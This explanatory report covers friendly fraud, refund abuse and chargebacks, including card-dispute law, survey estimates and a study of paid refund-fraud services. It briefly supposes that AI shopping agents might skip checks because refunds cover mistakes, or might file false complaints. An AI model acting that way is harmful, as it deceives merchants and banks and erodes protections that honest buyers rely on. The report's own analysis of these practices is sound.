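# Friendly fraud, refund abuse and chargeback gaming, and whether AI agents would be selected to exploit consumer protections

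## The protections buyers have and what counts as abusing them

Friendly fraud, also called first-party misuse, occurs when a cardholder disputes a legitimate purchase. Refund abuse occurs outside the banking system, when a customer gets a refund, replacement or return from a shop or online marketplace on false or bad-faith grounds. Both rely on protections such as dispute rights, return policies and marketplace guarantees, which exist so that buyers can get their money back after a bad purchase. Merchants usually bear the cost, and for about twenty years they, banks and card networks have tried to distinguish customers who need these protections from those who use them to get goods for free. A newer concern is AI shopping agents, software built on an AI model that chooses, buys, returns or disputes purchases for a person. Competition among these agents might reward those that exploit refunds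 over those that buy well.

A buyer who orders a $200 pair of walking boots from a small seller on an online marketplace, pays by credit card, and receives a cheaper model can seek a refund in three ways. The buyer can ask the seller for a refund under its return policy. If the seller refuses or doesn't reply, the buyer can claim under the marketplace's guarantee, and the platform then refunds the buyer and usually tries to recover the money from the seller. Or the buyer can dispute the charge with the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The issuer may then reverse the payment through the acquirer, the bank or processor that takes card payments for the merchant. This reversal is called a chargeback, and the merchant loses the money. The complaint is the same each time, but different people judge it under different rules, only some of which are law.

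### What the law guarantees

In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 sets minimum protections for credit card users, and Regulation Z implements it. The official text of the rule, *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines a "billing error" to include a charge for goods that the consumer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. This would cover a buyer who received the wrong boots, or whose parcel came late or went to the wrong address. The rule excludes disputes over the quality of accepted goods, so a buyer who accepts the right boots and then finds that they leak cannot claim a billing error.

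The buyer has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to get a written notice to the issuer, and does not have to contact the seller first. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and never later than 90 days. Until then, the buyer may withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report it as delinquent.

Some of the rules favour the buyer. *Card Disputes Outline* (2023), from the trade body Utah's Credit Unions, says, "Much of the time, consumer is gonna win. Get used to it." An issuer may credit the buyer without investigating. If it does investigate, it may not deny a claim solely because the buyer ignored a particular request, although it may end the investigation if it has no other information. Once the deadline passes, it generally cannot take back a credit, even if new evidence shows that no error occurred. It also may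 not close or restrict an account solely because the buyer used these rights in good faith, which leaves room to act against buyers who used them in bad faith.

A second right does cover the leaking boots. A credit cardholder may raise against the issuer most of the claims they could raise against the merchant, according to Benton (2016) in *Credit and Debit Card Issuers' Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. This right has stricter conditions. The buyer must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant, the price must exceed $50, and the sale must have taken place in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online sale took place. The claim also cannot exceed what the buyer still owes on that purchase. The statute, published by GovInfo, removes the price and distance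 conditions for some merchants, chiefly those with ties to the issuer.

A third rule covers stolen cards. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, or at zero if the thief used only the card number, as in most online fraud. The issuer may ask the cardholder for a signed statement, but not for one under penalty of perjury, and it need not investigate if it does not seek to hold the cardholder liable. Use counts as unauthorised only if the user had no authority to use the card and the cardholder received no benefit. Someone who lends a card to a relative who then overspends remains liable until the issuer hears that the relative may no longer use it.

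Federal law guarantees debit card buyers much less protection than credit card buyers. Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers errors in the transfer itself, such as a theft or a double charge, but generally not complaints about the goods. Benton attributes the gap to the act's age, since shoppers could not yet pay by debit card at the till when Congress passed it. The gap has mattered more as debit card use has grown. By 2012 Americans were making 47 billion debit card payments a year, compared with 26.2 billion by credit card.

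In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card lender jointly liable with the merchant for breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item's cash price is more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets online buyers withdraw from most purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and standard delivery. The buyer usually pays the return postage and is liable for any loss of value caused by handling the goods more than is needed to check them. For example, a buyer can try on boots at home but may get a smaller refund after hiking in them. Of these legal rights, only the EU right of withdrawal requires no complaint, so buyers don't need to invent one to use it.

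### What sellers and networks add, and why

Protections beyond that legal minimum are voluntary. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which connect issuers to acquirers, run their own dispute systems. *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (Mattei and van Wezel, 2025), a report by the research firm Datos Insights that Visa distributes, says those systems cover goods that never arrive, differ from their description or turn out defective. An American who bought the boots by debit card would depend on the networks' systems. US federal law gives buyers no general right to return goods they simply no longer want, so a 30-day return window there is largely up to the shop.

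Legal protections are harder for a business to take away than voluntary ones. A bank cannot contract out of Regulations E and Z, as Utah's Credit Unions point out, and network rules do not alter a bank's duties under them. But a shop can shorten its return window for future sales at any time, and a marketplace can narrow its guarantee. eBay (2019) did something similar when it announced new cover against "returns abuse" for its Top Rated Sellers. From October 2019, those in the United States who offered 30-day returns could give a partial refund for an item that came back opened, used or damaged. If abuse becomes expensive, voluntary protections are the most likely to shrink, and honest customers will lose them too.

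Refund guarantees allow many sales that fear of being cheated would have blocked. Suppose a pair of boots is worth $250 to a buyer, who must pay a stranger $200 for them. The buyer gains $50 if the seller is honest and loses $200 if not, so a buyer who weighs gains and losses equally will go ahead only if the chance of an honest seller exceeds 80%. If a guarantee returns the money nine times in ten, the expected loss from a dishonest seller falls to $20, and the buyer will go ahead if the chance of an honest one exceeds about 29%.

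Buyers can also infer quality from a guarantee. Sellers of good boots rarely have to honour one, so offering it costs them less than it costs sellers of bad boots. A working paper co-written by the economist Steven Tadelis treats marketplaces' buyer protection as this kind of warranty, alongside the reputation scores and badges that platforms also use to signal quality.

eBay provides a measurement. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied what happened when the marketplace added buyer protection to a system that already gave badges to reputable sellers. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Platform Protection Insurance on Buyers and Sellers*, who reviewed earlier work on guarantees, class the design as a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cut-off; the outcomes were prices and the likelihood of a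 sale. With the guarantee in place, sellers' prices rose but the badge earned a smaller premium, as one would expect if buyers had less need of it. Sellers improved their quality, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. Hui and colleagues estimate that total welfare, the combined gain to everyone trading, went up by 2.9%.

That result does not hold everywhere. Cai, Jin, Liu and Zhou (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese equivalent of eBay, and found that stronger buyer protection was associated with worse evaluations of sellers. In their model, buyers who expect their money back trust more readily, which attracts opportunistic sellers and can tempt them to cheat more. Roberts (2011), as summarised by Luo and colleagues, found that a money-back promise had no significant effect on prices or sales. The terms of a guarantee probably matter a good deal. It should drive out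 cheating sellers if they have to pay for the refunds, but may instead bring them customers if the platform pays.

### From honest mistake to fraud

All these studies are about how guarantees change sellers' behavior, but guarantees change buyers' behavior too. Buyers' conduct falls along a range with no sharp breaks, with honest mistakes at one end. For example, a buyer receives the boots, doesn't recognize the seller's trading name on the card statement, and reports a theft that never happened.

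The next category is heavy but lawful use. A customer orders the boots in three sizes and returns two pairs, or claims every benefit the terms provide. The seller may lose money on such a customer, but the customer hasn't lied and has only done what the policy allows.

A customer acts in bad faith when they use a protection in a way that defeats its purpose, whether or not they lie. The standard example is buying a pair of boots, wearing them on a planned holiday and returning them afterwards, which retailers call wardrobing. Another is disputing the charge with the bank to get around a return window that has closed. The most serious case is plain fraud, such as swearing that the boots never arrived when they did.

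Sources differ on how much of this range counts as friendly fraud. Visa defines it as disputing a legitimate transaction made by the cardholder or someone in their household, including when the cardholder has forgotten the merchant's name or a relative has used a saved card. Mattei and van Wezel use a narrower definition, under which consumers must *know* that they authorised the purchase. In their firm's 2024 survey, 12% of American respondents said they had disputed a purchase of their own or their family's by mistake, 5% because they could not pay and 6% because they did not want to. In Britain the figures were 8%, 5% and 4%. Counting mistakes therefore roughly doubles the measured rate. The survey question was muddled, since it covered disputes that people made "knowing" the purchase was theirs but offered "I was mistaken" as an answer.

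Refund abuse is also hard to define precisely. The definition in *Refund abuse*, by the payments company Stripe, includes empty-box returns and false delivery claims, which few would defend. It also includes "policy loophole exploitation", in which someone reads a policy closely for edge cases such as free return shipping with no minimum order. Stripe says people who do this often run several accounts, and it treats claims near the end of the return window as a warning sign. Running several accounts is a fair reason for suspicion, but a customer with one account who reads the terms and uses them has broken no promise. Stripe sells fraud detection and Visa sells dispute tools, so both have some commercial interest in a broad definition.

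The law is more favourable to claimants than Visa's description of friendly fraud in two ways. Visa describes friendly fraudsters as people who bypass the merchant and go straight to the bank, but Regulation Z expressly allows this when goods never arrive. Visa also lists disputes over an item's quality among the common scenarios, but a buyer whose boots leak may have a valid claim. Neither act is evidence of dishonesty by itself. Defining abuse more narrowly as a false claim, meaning a refund request or dispute that the claimant knows to be untrue, avoids most of this disagreement, but it leaves out the holidaymaker who returns worn boots without saying they were worn.

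### Two kinds of moral hazard

Economists use the term moral hazard for the way people change their behaviour when they are protected from loss. Protected buyers can take less care before a loss, and they can make false or inflated claims afterwards, such as reporting that boots never arrived when they did. In the calculation above, the boots were worth the risk only if the stranger was at least 80% likely to be honest. If a refund were certain and effortless, they would be worth buying however small that likelihood was, and the buyer would have no reason to read the seller's reviews or check the size chart.

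Buyers who take less care make more purchases that really do go wrong, and every claim they file as a result may be true. Even a careful buyer can file a false claim about a purchase that went well. Both show up on a merchant's books as more refunds, but they respond to different remedies. Making buyers bear part of each loss gives them a reason to choose better, but it also penalises honest buyers. Checking evidence catches invented claims but does nothing about carelessness. An AI shopping agent might skip its checks because refunds cover the mistakes, or it might buy carefully and then file false complaints.

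Evidence on the first kind is thin. Luo and colleagues reviewed three earlier studies of guarantees, none of which measured buyers' behaviour. Their own study did. A food-sharing app introduced insurance for all buyers, but a glitch hid the news from anyone who had not updated the app, so the researchers could compare informed and uninformed buyers across more than 5.4 million data points. Informed buyers spent more, ordered more often and tried a wider variety of products and sellers, but they did not buy more from lower-quality sellers. Luo and colleagues call that last finding preliminary and short-run. Food is also a weak test, because a refund does not undo a bad meal, so even a fully insured diner has reason to choose carefully. Buyers should be more tempted to stop checking when they buy boots, where a refund covers nearly the whole loss.

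## How a card dispute works and how buyers misuse it

Suppose an American uses a credit card to buy a $60 rucksack from a small online shop. The courier's records show a delivery to the right address, but the buyer tells the bank that issued the card that nothing came. The buyer may be lying, a thief may have taken the parcel from the doorstep, or a housemate may have put it in a cupboard. The bank cannot easily tell these cases apart.

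### One $60 order, from claim to ruling

The buyer starts a dispute by filing a claim with the card issuer, often through a banking app. The buyer knows whether the rucksack arrived, and the shop has the order details and tracking record, but the issuer has little more than the amount, the date and the shop's name. Card network rules usually give the buyer around 120 days from the purchase or expected delivery to file, compared with 60 days under Regulation Z. Handling each dispute costs US issuers $9.08 to $10.32, according to Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025).

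The issuer then gives the dispute a reason code from the card network's list to identify the type of complaint, such as a stolen card, missing goods or a duplicate charge. The code determines what the shop must prove. If the complaint is missing goods, the shop needs evidence of delivery. If it is a stolen card, the shop needs evidence that the cardholder made the purchase. The code records only what the buyer alleged, so any statistics based on it also reflect buyers' claims, which may not be what happened.

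The issuer may give the buyer a provisional credit, a refund it can still reverse, while it investigates the claim. The credit matters more to debit card customers, who have already paid, than to credit card customers, who may withhold the $60 during the investigation. For errors that Regulation E covers, such as a reported theft, the bank has 10 business days to decide, or up to 90 days for a card purchase if it credits the account while it investigates. The issuer funds the credit until it recovers the money from the merchant's side.

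The buyer's bank recovers the money through a chargeback. The card network passes the claim to the acquirer, which takes $60 from the shop's account and usually adds a fee. The shop has then lost both the rucksack and the payment. In Mastercard's outline of the process, a shop can accept or contest a dispute before it becomes a formal chargeback, but a shop without an early-warning service may learn of the dispute only when the acquirer takes the money.

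The shop can accept the loss or reply with evidence (known as representment), such as the order, the tracking record and any messages from the buyer. If the buyer denies making the purchase, the shop can add the IP address, email address and device used for the order, which the issuer can compare with the customer's mobile banking sessions. Network rules have typically given the acquirer 30 to 45 days to respond, and the acquirer keeps part of that time for itself. The shop pays for preparing the response and loses the dispute if it misses the deadline.

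The issuer reviews the reply. If it accepts the evidence, the $60 goes back to the shop, and the issuer must either charge the buyer again or absorb the loss. If it rejects the evidence, the two banks can argue for another round, usually over about a month, and then ask the card network to decide the case from the documents. The losing side pays the network's fees, typically several hundred dollars, so few merchants have reason to take a $60 dispute that far.

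The case between the banks follows the card network's deadlines and can outlast Regulation Z's 90-day limit, after which the issuer generally cannot take back the buyer's credit. An issuer that loses the case after that may have to cover the $60 itself.

### Why weak claims often succeed

The issuer has to judge a delivery it did not see. A tracking record can show that a parcel reached an address, but not who picked it up. When a credit card customer reports missing goods, Regulation Z bars the issuer from denying the claim until a reasonable investigation shows that the merchant delivered or sent them as agreed. The shop could often clear up the problem if the buyer asked it first, but consumers go straight to the issuer in 75% of disputes, according to Mastercard's *Chargebacks*, a report on a survey of 300 executives at large merchants and issuers. Mastercard sponsored the survey and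 sells tools for settling disputes early.

The buyer, unlike the merchant, is the issuer's customer. Mattei and van Wezel explain that network rules put the loss from a fraudulent online purchase on the merchant and the loss from an in-person one on the issuer. Most friendly fraud involves online purchases. If an issuer accepts a false claim about one, it therefore usually loses little beyond its handling costs, but if it rejects a true claim, it may lose a customer and break the law. Mattei and van Wezel asked 11 issuers how they handle the evidence merchants submit under Visa's newer rules. On average, the issuers wrote off 36% of cases with such evidence and refunded the cardholder anyway.

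A shop with good evidence may still decide not to use it. Mastercard reports that merchants spend an average of $82 in internal costs and $46 in outside fees on each chargeback, a total of more than twice the price of the rucksack. The shop loses some of that money whether or not it replies, so it should compare only the extra cost of replying with what it can expect to win back.

Merchants win 16.7% of disputes coded as fraud, according to the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), an annual survey by a trade association. At that rate, replying to a $60 dispute would recover $10 on average, which equals 24 minutes of wages for an employee paid $25 an hour. The rate does not cover disputes over missing parcels, and it probably includes disputes that merchants never contested, so a well-documented reply should do better. But even with a 50% chance of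 winning, a reply would recover only $30 on average.

Merchants lose some of the disputes they initially win, because the issuer can reopen the case. After these reversals, merchants recover their money in 10.7% of cases on average, according to Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026). Chargebacks911, which contests disputes on merchants' behalf, surveyed more than 250 merchants. Among large merchants, 96.6% said they contested at least some friendly fraud, compared with 60.3% of small businesses.

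Many merchants instead pay for alerts that let them refund a buyer before a dispute becomes a chargeback. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, notes that merchants who do this lose the chance to contest the dispute. Chargebacks911 argues that automatic refunds encourage more disputes by guaranteeing a payout. The company earns money when merchants contest disputes, but the problem it describes is plausible. Each shop saves money by conceding a small claim, but this teaches buyers that small claims succeed, which hurts other shops too.

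### Confusion, impatience and false claims

Many disputes of legitimate purchases begin with an honest mistake, such as failing to recognise a trading name or forgetting a subscription. Mastercard's *What is first-party fraud, and why is it so hard to tackle?* (2024, updated June 2026) reports that 48% of consumers have disputed at least one charge that they later realised was legitimate. That is four times the 12% of Americans who admitted to such a mistake in Datos Insights' 2024 survey, even though Datos worked on both. The muddled wording of the 2024 survey question probably explains much of the gap, since anyone who had made an honest mistake could reasonably have answered no.

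Merchants cause some of the confusion. In a Chargebacks911 survey, only about half of merchants knew exactly how their name appears on customers' statements. Among merchants with recurring billing, more than a quarter sent no reminder, and another 17% sent one only after charging the customer.

Other buyers know what they bought but lose patience with the merchant. When a parcel is late or a promised refund takes a week to arrive, they dispute the charge with their bank. Chargebacks911 attributes this partly to buyers mistakenly believing that a chargeback is the same as a refund. If both go through, the buyer gets the money twice. In its survey, 36.8% of merchants were worried about disputes that customers file while a refund is pending. These cases are hard to classify because a buyer who has returned the rucksack and is still waiting for the refund has a right to the $60, and does something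 wrong only by keeping a second payment.

Deliberate false claims come from buyers who know that the merchant owes them nothing. Mattei and van Wezel trace the growth of these claims to genuine disputes, through which online shoppers with real complaints discovered how easy it was to report a purchase as fraud instead. Disputes then multiplied when the pandemic cancelled many trips, and social media posts explained how to file them. In a survey by Mattei and van Wezel's firm, 7% of respondents in Singapore said they had disputed a purchase because they could not pay for it and 9% because they did not want to, slightly more than in the United States or Britain. In all three countries, younger people more often said they could not pay, and older people more often said they did not want to. This age pattern is tentative because some of the age groups had fewer than 100 respondents.

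Clearer merchant names on card statements would prevent many mistaken disputes, and quicker refunds would satisfy many impatient buyers, but neither would stop buyers who lie. An estimate that counts all three groups together is therefore a poor measure of dishonesty.

### How much of the dispute volume is friendly fraud

Chargebacks911 reports that friendly fraud makes up 43.8% of chargebacks. It averaged merchants' own estimates, leaving out merchants who could not give one, and did not examine the disputes themselves. Its definition of friendly fraud includes deliberate disputes, accidental disputes and bank errors. The company advises readers to treat its survey numbers as directional rather than exact.

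The company also considers 43.8% too low. It cites a Visa figure of 75%, without saying how Visa arrived at it, and puts the share in its own data at 86%. Merchants hire the company to fight disputes they think are illegitimate, so such disputes probably make up more of its caseload than usual. It also has a commercial interest in a high figure.

Mattei and van Wezel, whose definition leaves out honest mistakes, report much smaller shares. Eighteen issuers attributed 14% of their chargebacks to friendly fraud, while 840 merchants attributed 21% of theirs. The researchers trust the merchants more, because merchants can see a customer's device, addresses and past orders. However, they project only 30.6 million cases worldwide in 2025, worth $3.9 billion. Datos also forecast 261 million chargebacks of all kinds for that year, according to Tearsheet's *The state of chargebacks* (2025). Friendly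 fraud would then make up about 12% of chargebacks, which is below even the issuers' estimate. A 21% share would mean roughly 55 million cases.

Mastercard's *The chargeback window of opportunity*, which also draws on Datos research, reports that merchants identify 45% of their chargebacks as fraudulent. That figure includes purchases by thieves with stolen cards as well as friendly fraud. Mastercard puts friendly fraud alone at about 20% of disputes in 2025, based on research with the firm Javelin, and counts accidental disputes as well as deliberate ones.

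The Merchant Risk Council puts friendly fraud at 17% of fraudulent disputes, or 21% in North America. If fraud accounts for 45% of chargebacks, the 17% figure equals only about 8% of all chargebacks. The issuers attributed 14% of all their chargebacks to friendly fraud and 57% to stolen cards and other third-party fraud, so friendly fraud made up about a fifth of their fraud cases, close to the Council's figure. Merchants are less consistent, since those in the Datos survey blamed their own customers for 21% of all chargebacks, which would be nearly half of the 45% they considered fraudulent.

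| Source | Who produced or paid for it | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargebacks911 | The company itself, which sells dispute services | 43.8% of chargebacks | Merchants' guesses, including mistakes by buyers and banks |
| Mattei and van Wezel | Datos Insights; Visa distributes the report | 14% (issuers) or 21% (merchants) of chargebacks | Purchases that buyers know they authorised |
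| Mastercard | Mastercard, with Javelin | About 20% of disputes | Deliberate and accidental disputes |
| Merchant Risk Council | The council, with Visa and its subsidiary Verifi | 17% of fraudulent disputes | Merchants' estimates of first-party misuse |

The narrower estimates suggest that between 8% and 21% of chargebacks are dishonest. They all still depend on merchants and banks judging their customers' honesty, usually without finding out what happened.

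Mastercard now expects 286 million chargebacks worldwide in 2026, worth $36.9 billion, and 359 million in 2029, worth $46.1 billion. These forecasts cover every chargeback, including those filed by people whose goods never arrived. Mastercard attributes part of the growth to more people shopping online, which would increase disputes even if buyers became no less honest.

### Whether it is growing

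In 2025 Verifi, a Visa subsidiary that sells dispute tools, published two opposite readings of the same Merchant Risk Council report. *First-party misuse continues to rise* highlighted that 62% of merchants saw an increase. Witten (2025) described "significant declines" in first-party misuse attacks in a post on the company's blog, *The evolution of first-party misuse*.

The two statements are based on different survey questions, both of which the council asked again in 2026. The first asks merchants whether they experienced a given type of fraud at all in the past 12 months. The share saying yes fell for every type in 2026, for the second year running, and this is the decline that Witten appears to mean. The second asks whether they think first-party misuse has increased, and 64% said yes in 2026. Both results can be true if fewer merchants suffer misuse but those that do suffer more of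 it. But by the council's own measure of its size, misuse did not change between 2024 and 2025, staying at 20% of fraudulent disputes.

The 2026 answers are also hard to reconcile. Refund and policy abuse, the most common type of fraud, had affected 41% of merchants, so first-party misuse can have affected no more than that. Yet 64% said first-party misuse had increased. The question about an increase went to payment staff as well as fraud staff, which may explain some of the difference, but many respondents were probably giving an impression rather than counting cases. The council seems to have swapped its definitions, describing refund abuse as the misuse of card disputes and first-party misuse as abuse after a customer receives a product. If respondents saw the same wording, some may have answered about the wrong problem.

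The fall from 20% to 17% in 2026 is not solid evidence of improvement either. Visa's edition of the same survey, the *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), notes that its sample of 1,278 included more merchants from Europe and Latin America than before and a smaller share from North America, where misuse remained at 21%. Within the sample, 38% of the council's own members reported a rise, compared with 70% of large merchants outside it, though only 69 members took part.

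In other surveys, the share of respondents reporting a rise in friendly fraud ranges from a minority to a large majority. The Paypers reports that the share was 43% among 1,504 professionals surveyed by the fraud-prevention company Ravelin in 2026. Chargebacks911 gives 73.7%, but that excludes merchants that had seen no change. Mattei and van Wezel found that 35% of the issuers they surveyed reported an increase between 2023 and 2024. Friendly fraud may well be growing, but the share of respondents who report an increase doesn't show how large the increase is.

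### The £3.5 billion estimate for Britain

The payments company emerchantpay, which sells services that help merchants with disputes, estimates that British consumers received £3.5 billion through friendly fraud in 12 months. According to its announcement, published by Financial IT as *£3.5Bn Claimed by Friendly Fraudsters Over 12 Months* (2026), 7.9 million people disputed a legitimate transaction, 6.5 million of them got money back, and the average was £441 "per claimant". The estimate includes innocent misunderstandings. emerchantpay's *Fraud frontiers* explains that it comes from a survey of 2,000 consumers.

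The total depends on which group the £441 average describes. Multiplying it by all 7.9 million people who filed a dispute gives £3.5 billion, while using only the 6.5 million who got money back gives £2.9 billion. The higher total is correct only if the average counts people whom banks turned down as receiving zero, which means successful claimants must have averaged about £536. But only 18% of successful claimants received more than £500, according to the trade site SecurityBrief UK, so a few very large refunds would have to pull the average up. More likely, emerchantpay averaged the refunds of successful claimants but multiplied the result by everyone who filed a dispute, which would make the headline total about £600 million too high.

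Even £2.9 billion is hard to reconcile with other estimates. At $1.30 to the pound, it is about $3.7 billion, nearly eight times the $479 million that Mattei and van Wezel project for the whole of Europe in 2026. The average British chargeback is $82, or about £63, according to Mastercard, so a typical claimant would need seven of them in a year to collect £441. Of those who had reported a legitimate transaction as unauthorised, 38% told emerchantpay they had done so more than twice, and banks also refund some customers without filing a chargeback. But gaps this large still suggest that respondents misremembered the amounts or included refunds of other kinds.

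### Shares of disputes, sales and customers

Independent data on chargebacks exist but are old. *Chargebacks* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2016), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used records from companies that process payments for merchants rather than a survey. The records covered more than 20% of US "signature-based" card payments, those that ran over the credit card networks without a PIN. Merchants ended up liable for 70% to 80% of chargebacks. About half of chargebacks were for fraud, but a false report of a stolen card gets the same reason code as a true one, so the study provides no estimate of friendly fraud.

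Hayashi and colleagues found that chargebacks were rare, at 1.6 for every 10,000 Visa and Mastercard sales and 6.5 cents for every $100 that customers spent. Rates were significantly higher for online and telephone purchases. In a follow-up on the arrival of chip cards, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that fraud chargebacks on these remote purchases had fallen in their data, although this kind of fraud had increased overall. They suspected that their data contained too few remote purchases, so processor records can mislead when they miss part of the market.

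How many sales friendly fraud affects depends on the chargeback rate as well as its share of chargebacks. If that share really is 43.8%, friendly fraud would affect about one sale in 14,000 at the Kansas City rate. It would affect one in 400 at the industry average given by Chargebacks911, which is 57 chargebacks for every 10,000 transactions. The rates differ partly because Chargebacks911 concentrates on online sellers, while the Kansas City data include shops where customers pay in person. To work out what friendly fraud costs, a seller therefore needs its own chargeback rate as well as the share.

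Friendly fraud's share of disputes can also rise when buyers are no less honest. Suppose that of 100 disputes, 50 involve stolen cards, 30 are genuine complaints about merchants and 20 are friendly fraud. If better security halves the stolen-card cases, 75 disputes remain, and friendly fraud's share rises from 20% to 27% even though there are still only 20 false claims.

The share of customers who have made a false claim also differs from the share of payments falsely disputed, because one person can file many claims or make thousands of honest purchases. In the Datos survey, 11% of Americans said they had *ever* disputed a purchase because they could not or did not want to pay. Someone who makes 300 card payments a year and one false claim in ten years has falsely disputed one payment in 3,000, but counts the same in that survey as someone who files one every month.

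## False returns and refund claims, from worn clothes to paid refund services

Unlike card issuers, shops and marketplaces set their own standards of proof for refunds, and they sometimes pay before anyone has looked at the goods. They have a commercial reason to be generous, since 71% of shoppers in one survey said a poor returns experience would make them less likely to use a retailer again. The survey is from *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), by the National Retail Federation (NRF), an American trade association, and Happy Returns, a UPS company that handles returns for online shops. Those who exploit this generosity range from shoppers who return worn clothes to businesses that lie to retailers for a fee.

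### Customers acting alone

A customer who wears a $120 jacket to a wedding and then returns it gets free use of it, and the shop may have to resell it at a discount. A customer who keeps the jacket and reports that it never arrived gains the whole $120, and the shop can check only the delivery record. A false report of damage has the same result if the shop accepts a photograph and doesn't ask for the jacket back. Other customers return a parcel containing an old jacket, fewer items than they claim, or nothing.

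NRF and Happy Returns asked 2,006 consumers whether they had done any of six things when returning products in the past year. The two organisations classed bracketing (ordering several versions of a product and returning some) as costly but normal, wardrobing as abuse, and the other four behaviours as fraud.

| Behaviour in the past year | All shoppers | Aged 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketing | 36% | 53% |
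| Wardrobing | 27% | 49% |
| Sending back fewer items than claimed | 21% | 37% |
| Sending back a different item | 20% | 39% |
| Tampering with the return label or tracking | 20% | 38% |
| Sending back an empty box | 18% | 33% |

These figures look too high. 20% of respondents admitted to returning a decoy within a single year, nearly twice the share of Americans who told Datos they had *ever* deliberately disputed a legitimate purchase. Part of the gap comes from the sample, which included only people who had returned an online purchase in the past 12 months. The four fraud rates are also suspiciously similar. About as many people admitted to tampering with a label, which takes some know-how, as to leaving an item out of a parcel, which anyone can do, even by accident. Some respondents may have said yes to everything. The headline figure, that 62% of consumers admit to costly or abusive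 behaviour, also includes bracketing, which the report calls normal shopping.

The answers about attitudes are easier to believe, because respondents didn't have to admit to doing anything wrong. Forty-five per cent of shoppers thought it acceptable to bend the rules on returns, particularly if the purchase had disappointed them or they believed the retailer could absorb the loss. Among the youngest group, 66% thought so.

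Researchers have studied such customers since at least 2008, when the marketing scholar Lloyd Harris published an early study of fraudulent returns. According to *Refunded but Rewarded* (Rashid and Rath, 2026), Harris documented how consumers exploit liberal return policies and identified psychological and situational factors that make them more likely to do so. A retailer can change the situation, for instance by asking more questions at the returns desk, but it can't do much about a customer's psychology. Later, Ketzenberg and colleagues used transaction data to group customers by how readily they return things. Such data doesn't depend on customers admitting to fraud, but it shows only that a customer returned a jacket, not whether they wore it first.

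Some customers profit from returns without saying anything false. Rashid and Rath tested the cashback programmes on six payment card accounts of their own. Three programmes reliably took the reward back after a refund, but one never did, so its customers could return everything they bought and still keep the reward.

### Refund services for hire

Lying to a customer service agent takes nerve and practice, so some people pay someone else to do it. Sun, Oest and colleagues (2021) were the first to study this trade, which they call "concession abuse as a service", in *Having Your Cake and Eating It*. A concession is a refund or replacement that a merchant gives an unhappy customer, and the abuse is getting one while keeping the goods.

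The researchers collected about 559,000 discussion threads from four underground forums, the latest from early 2019. They read 1,000 randomly chosen threads from each forum and labelled each thread as an advertisement for a refund service, a request to buy one, discussion and advice, or unrelated. They used the labelled threads to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort text, and ran it on the whole collection. On labelled threads held back from training, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.88. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses relevant threads or picks out irrelevant ones.

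About 57,000 threads, a tenth of the total, concerned refund abuse. The researchers found 2,251 providers of refund services in these threads, and 264 merchants that the providers advertised as targets. Fewer than half of the providers named any merchant publicly, and many of the rest invited customers to ask privately, so the true number of targets was probably higher.

Customers need no skill to use a refund service, only enough money for the fee. They place an ordinary order and give the details to the provider, who contacts the merchant, invents a complaint and argues for the refund. The most common complaint is that the parcel never arrived. Providers can buy anything else they need, such as a forged document or a way to resell replacement goods, from other people on the same forums, so each seller has to be good at only one thing. Middlemen keep buyers and sellers anonymous and stop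 them from cheating each other.

Providers charged 15% to 30% of the order's value, with a minimum of $30 to $50. At a 25% fee, a customer who gets a refund on a $1,000 laptop keeps the laptop and $750. On a $60 order, a $35 minimum would take more than half the refund, so most small false claims probably come from people acting alone. Fees did not differ significantly between providers with strong and weak reputations, or between old and new ones. That is odd, since customers have good reason to fear being cheated, and it may mean that many providers could do the job well enough.

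Newcomers learned quickly, helped by tutorials and advice from experienced members. Sun and colleagues identified 116 people who first bought a refund service and later sold one, and half of them did so within 67 days of their first purchase request. They also found that half of the 94 beginners who reported a failed attempt and then a successful one reported their first success within 47 days of joining a forum. Both groups exclude beginners who failed and gave up, so the average newcomer must have done worse.

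Few of these people were involved in many kinds of fraud. Of 49,720 forum users involved in refund abuse, about a quarter also took part in discussions of stolen login details, which refund services sometimes use. Fewer than 1% were involved in phishing, and the same was true of ransomware and the other scams the researchers checked. Sun and colleagues suggest that refund abuse requires different skills. It may also appeal to people who would not consider themselves criminals. One forum user advised others to "just refund big companies, not small shops that can't afford the loss". Shoppers gave NRF and Happy Returns much the same excuse. Providers also preferred large companies for a practical reason: they are more willing to accept a loss to keep a customer satisfied.

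The researchers could not reliably total the money from the forum posts, so they joined a Telegram group run by one well-known provider. Between November 2019 and February 2020, its 1,076 members posted 227 screenshots of refund confirmations. Only 85 showed an amount, and these totaled $81,159, or about $955 each. If the other refunds were similar, the total would be roughly $217,000 in just over three months.

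Screenshots like these also serve as advertising, and Sun and colleagues could not authenticate them all. Two large American merchants confirmed several, including a $374.30 refund to someone who had claimed non-delivery. Multiplying the total by 2,251 would give too high a figure, because this provider's reputation was in the top 1% on its forum and most others must have done less business.

Attempts usually failed because merchants investigated expensive orders, opened returned parcels, or asked for evidence that the provider could not forge. Without such checks, losses could be large even under a strict policy. Amazon paid refunds only after receiving a return, yet one person took €300,000 from it by repeatedly sending back worthless parcels. Sun and colleagues think Amazon probably failed to inspect them.

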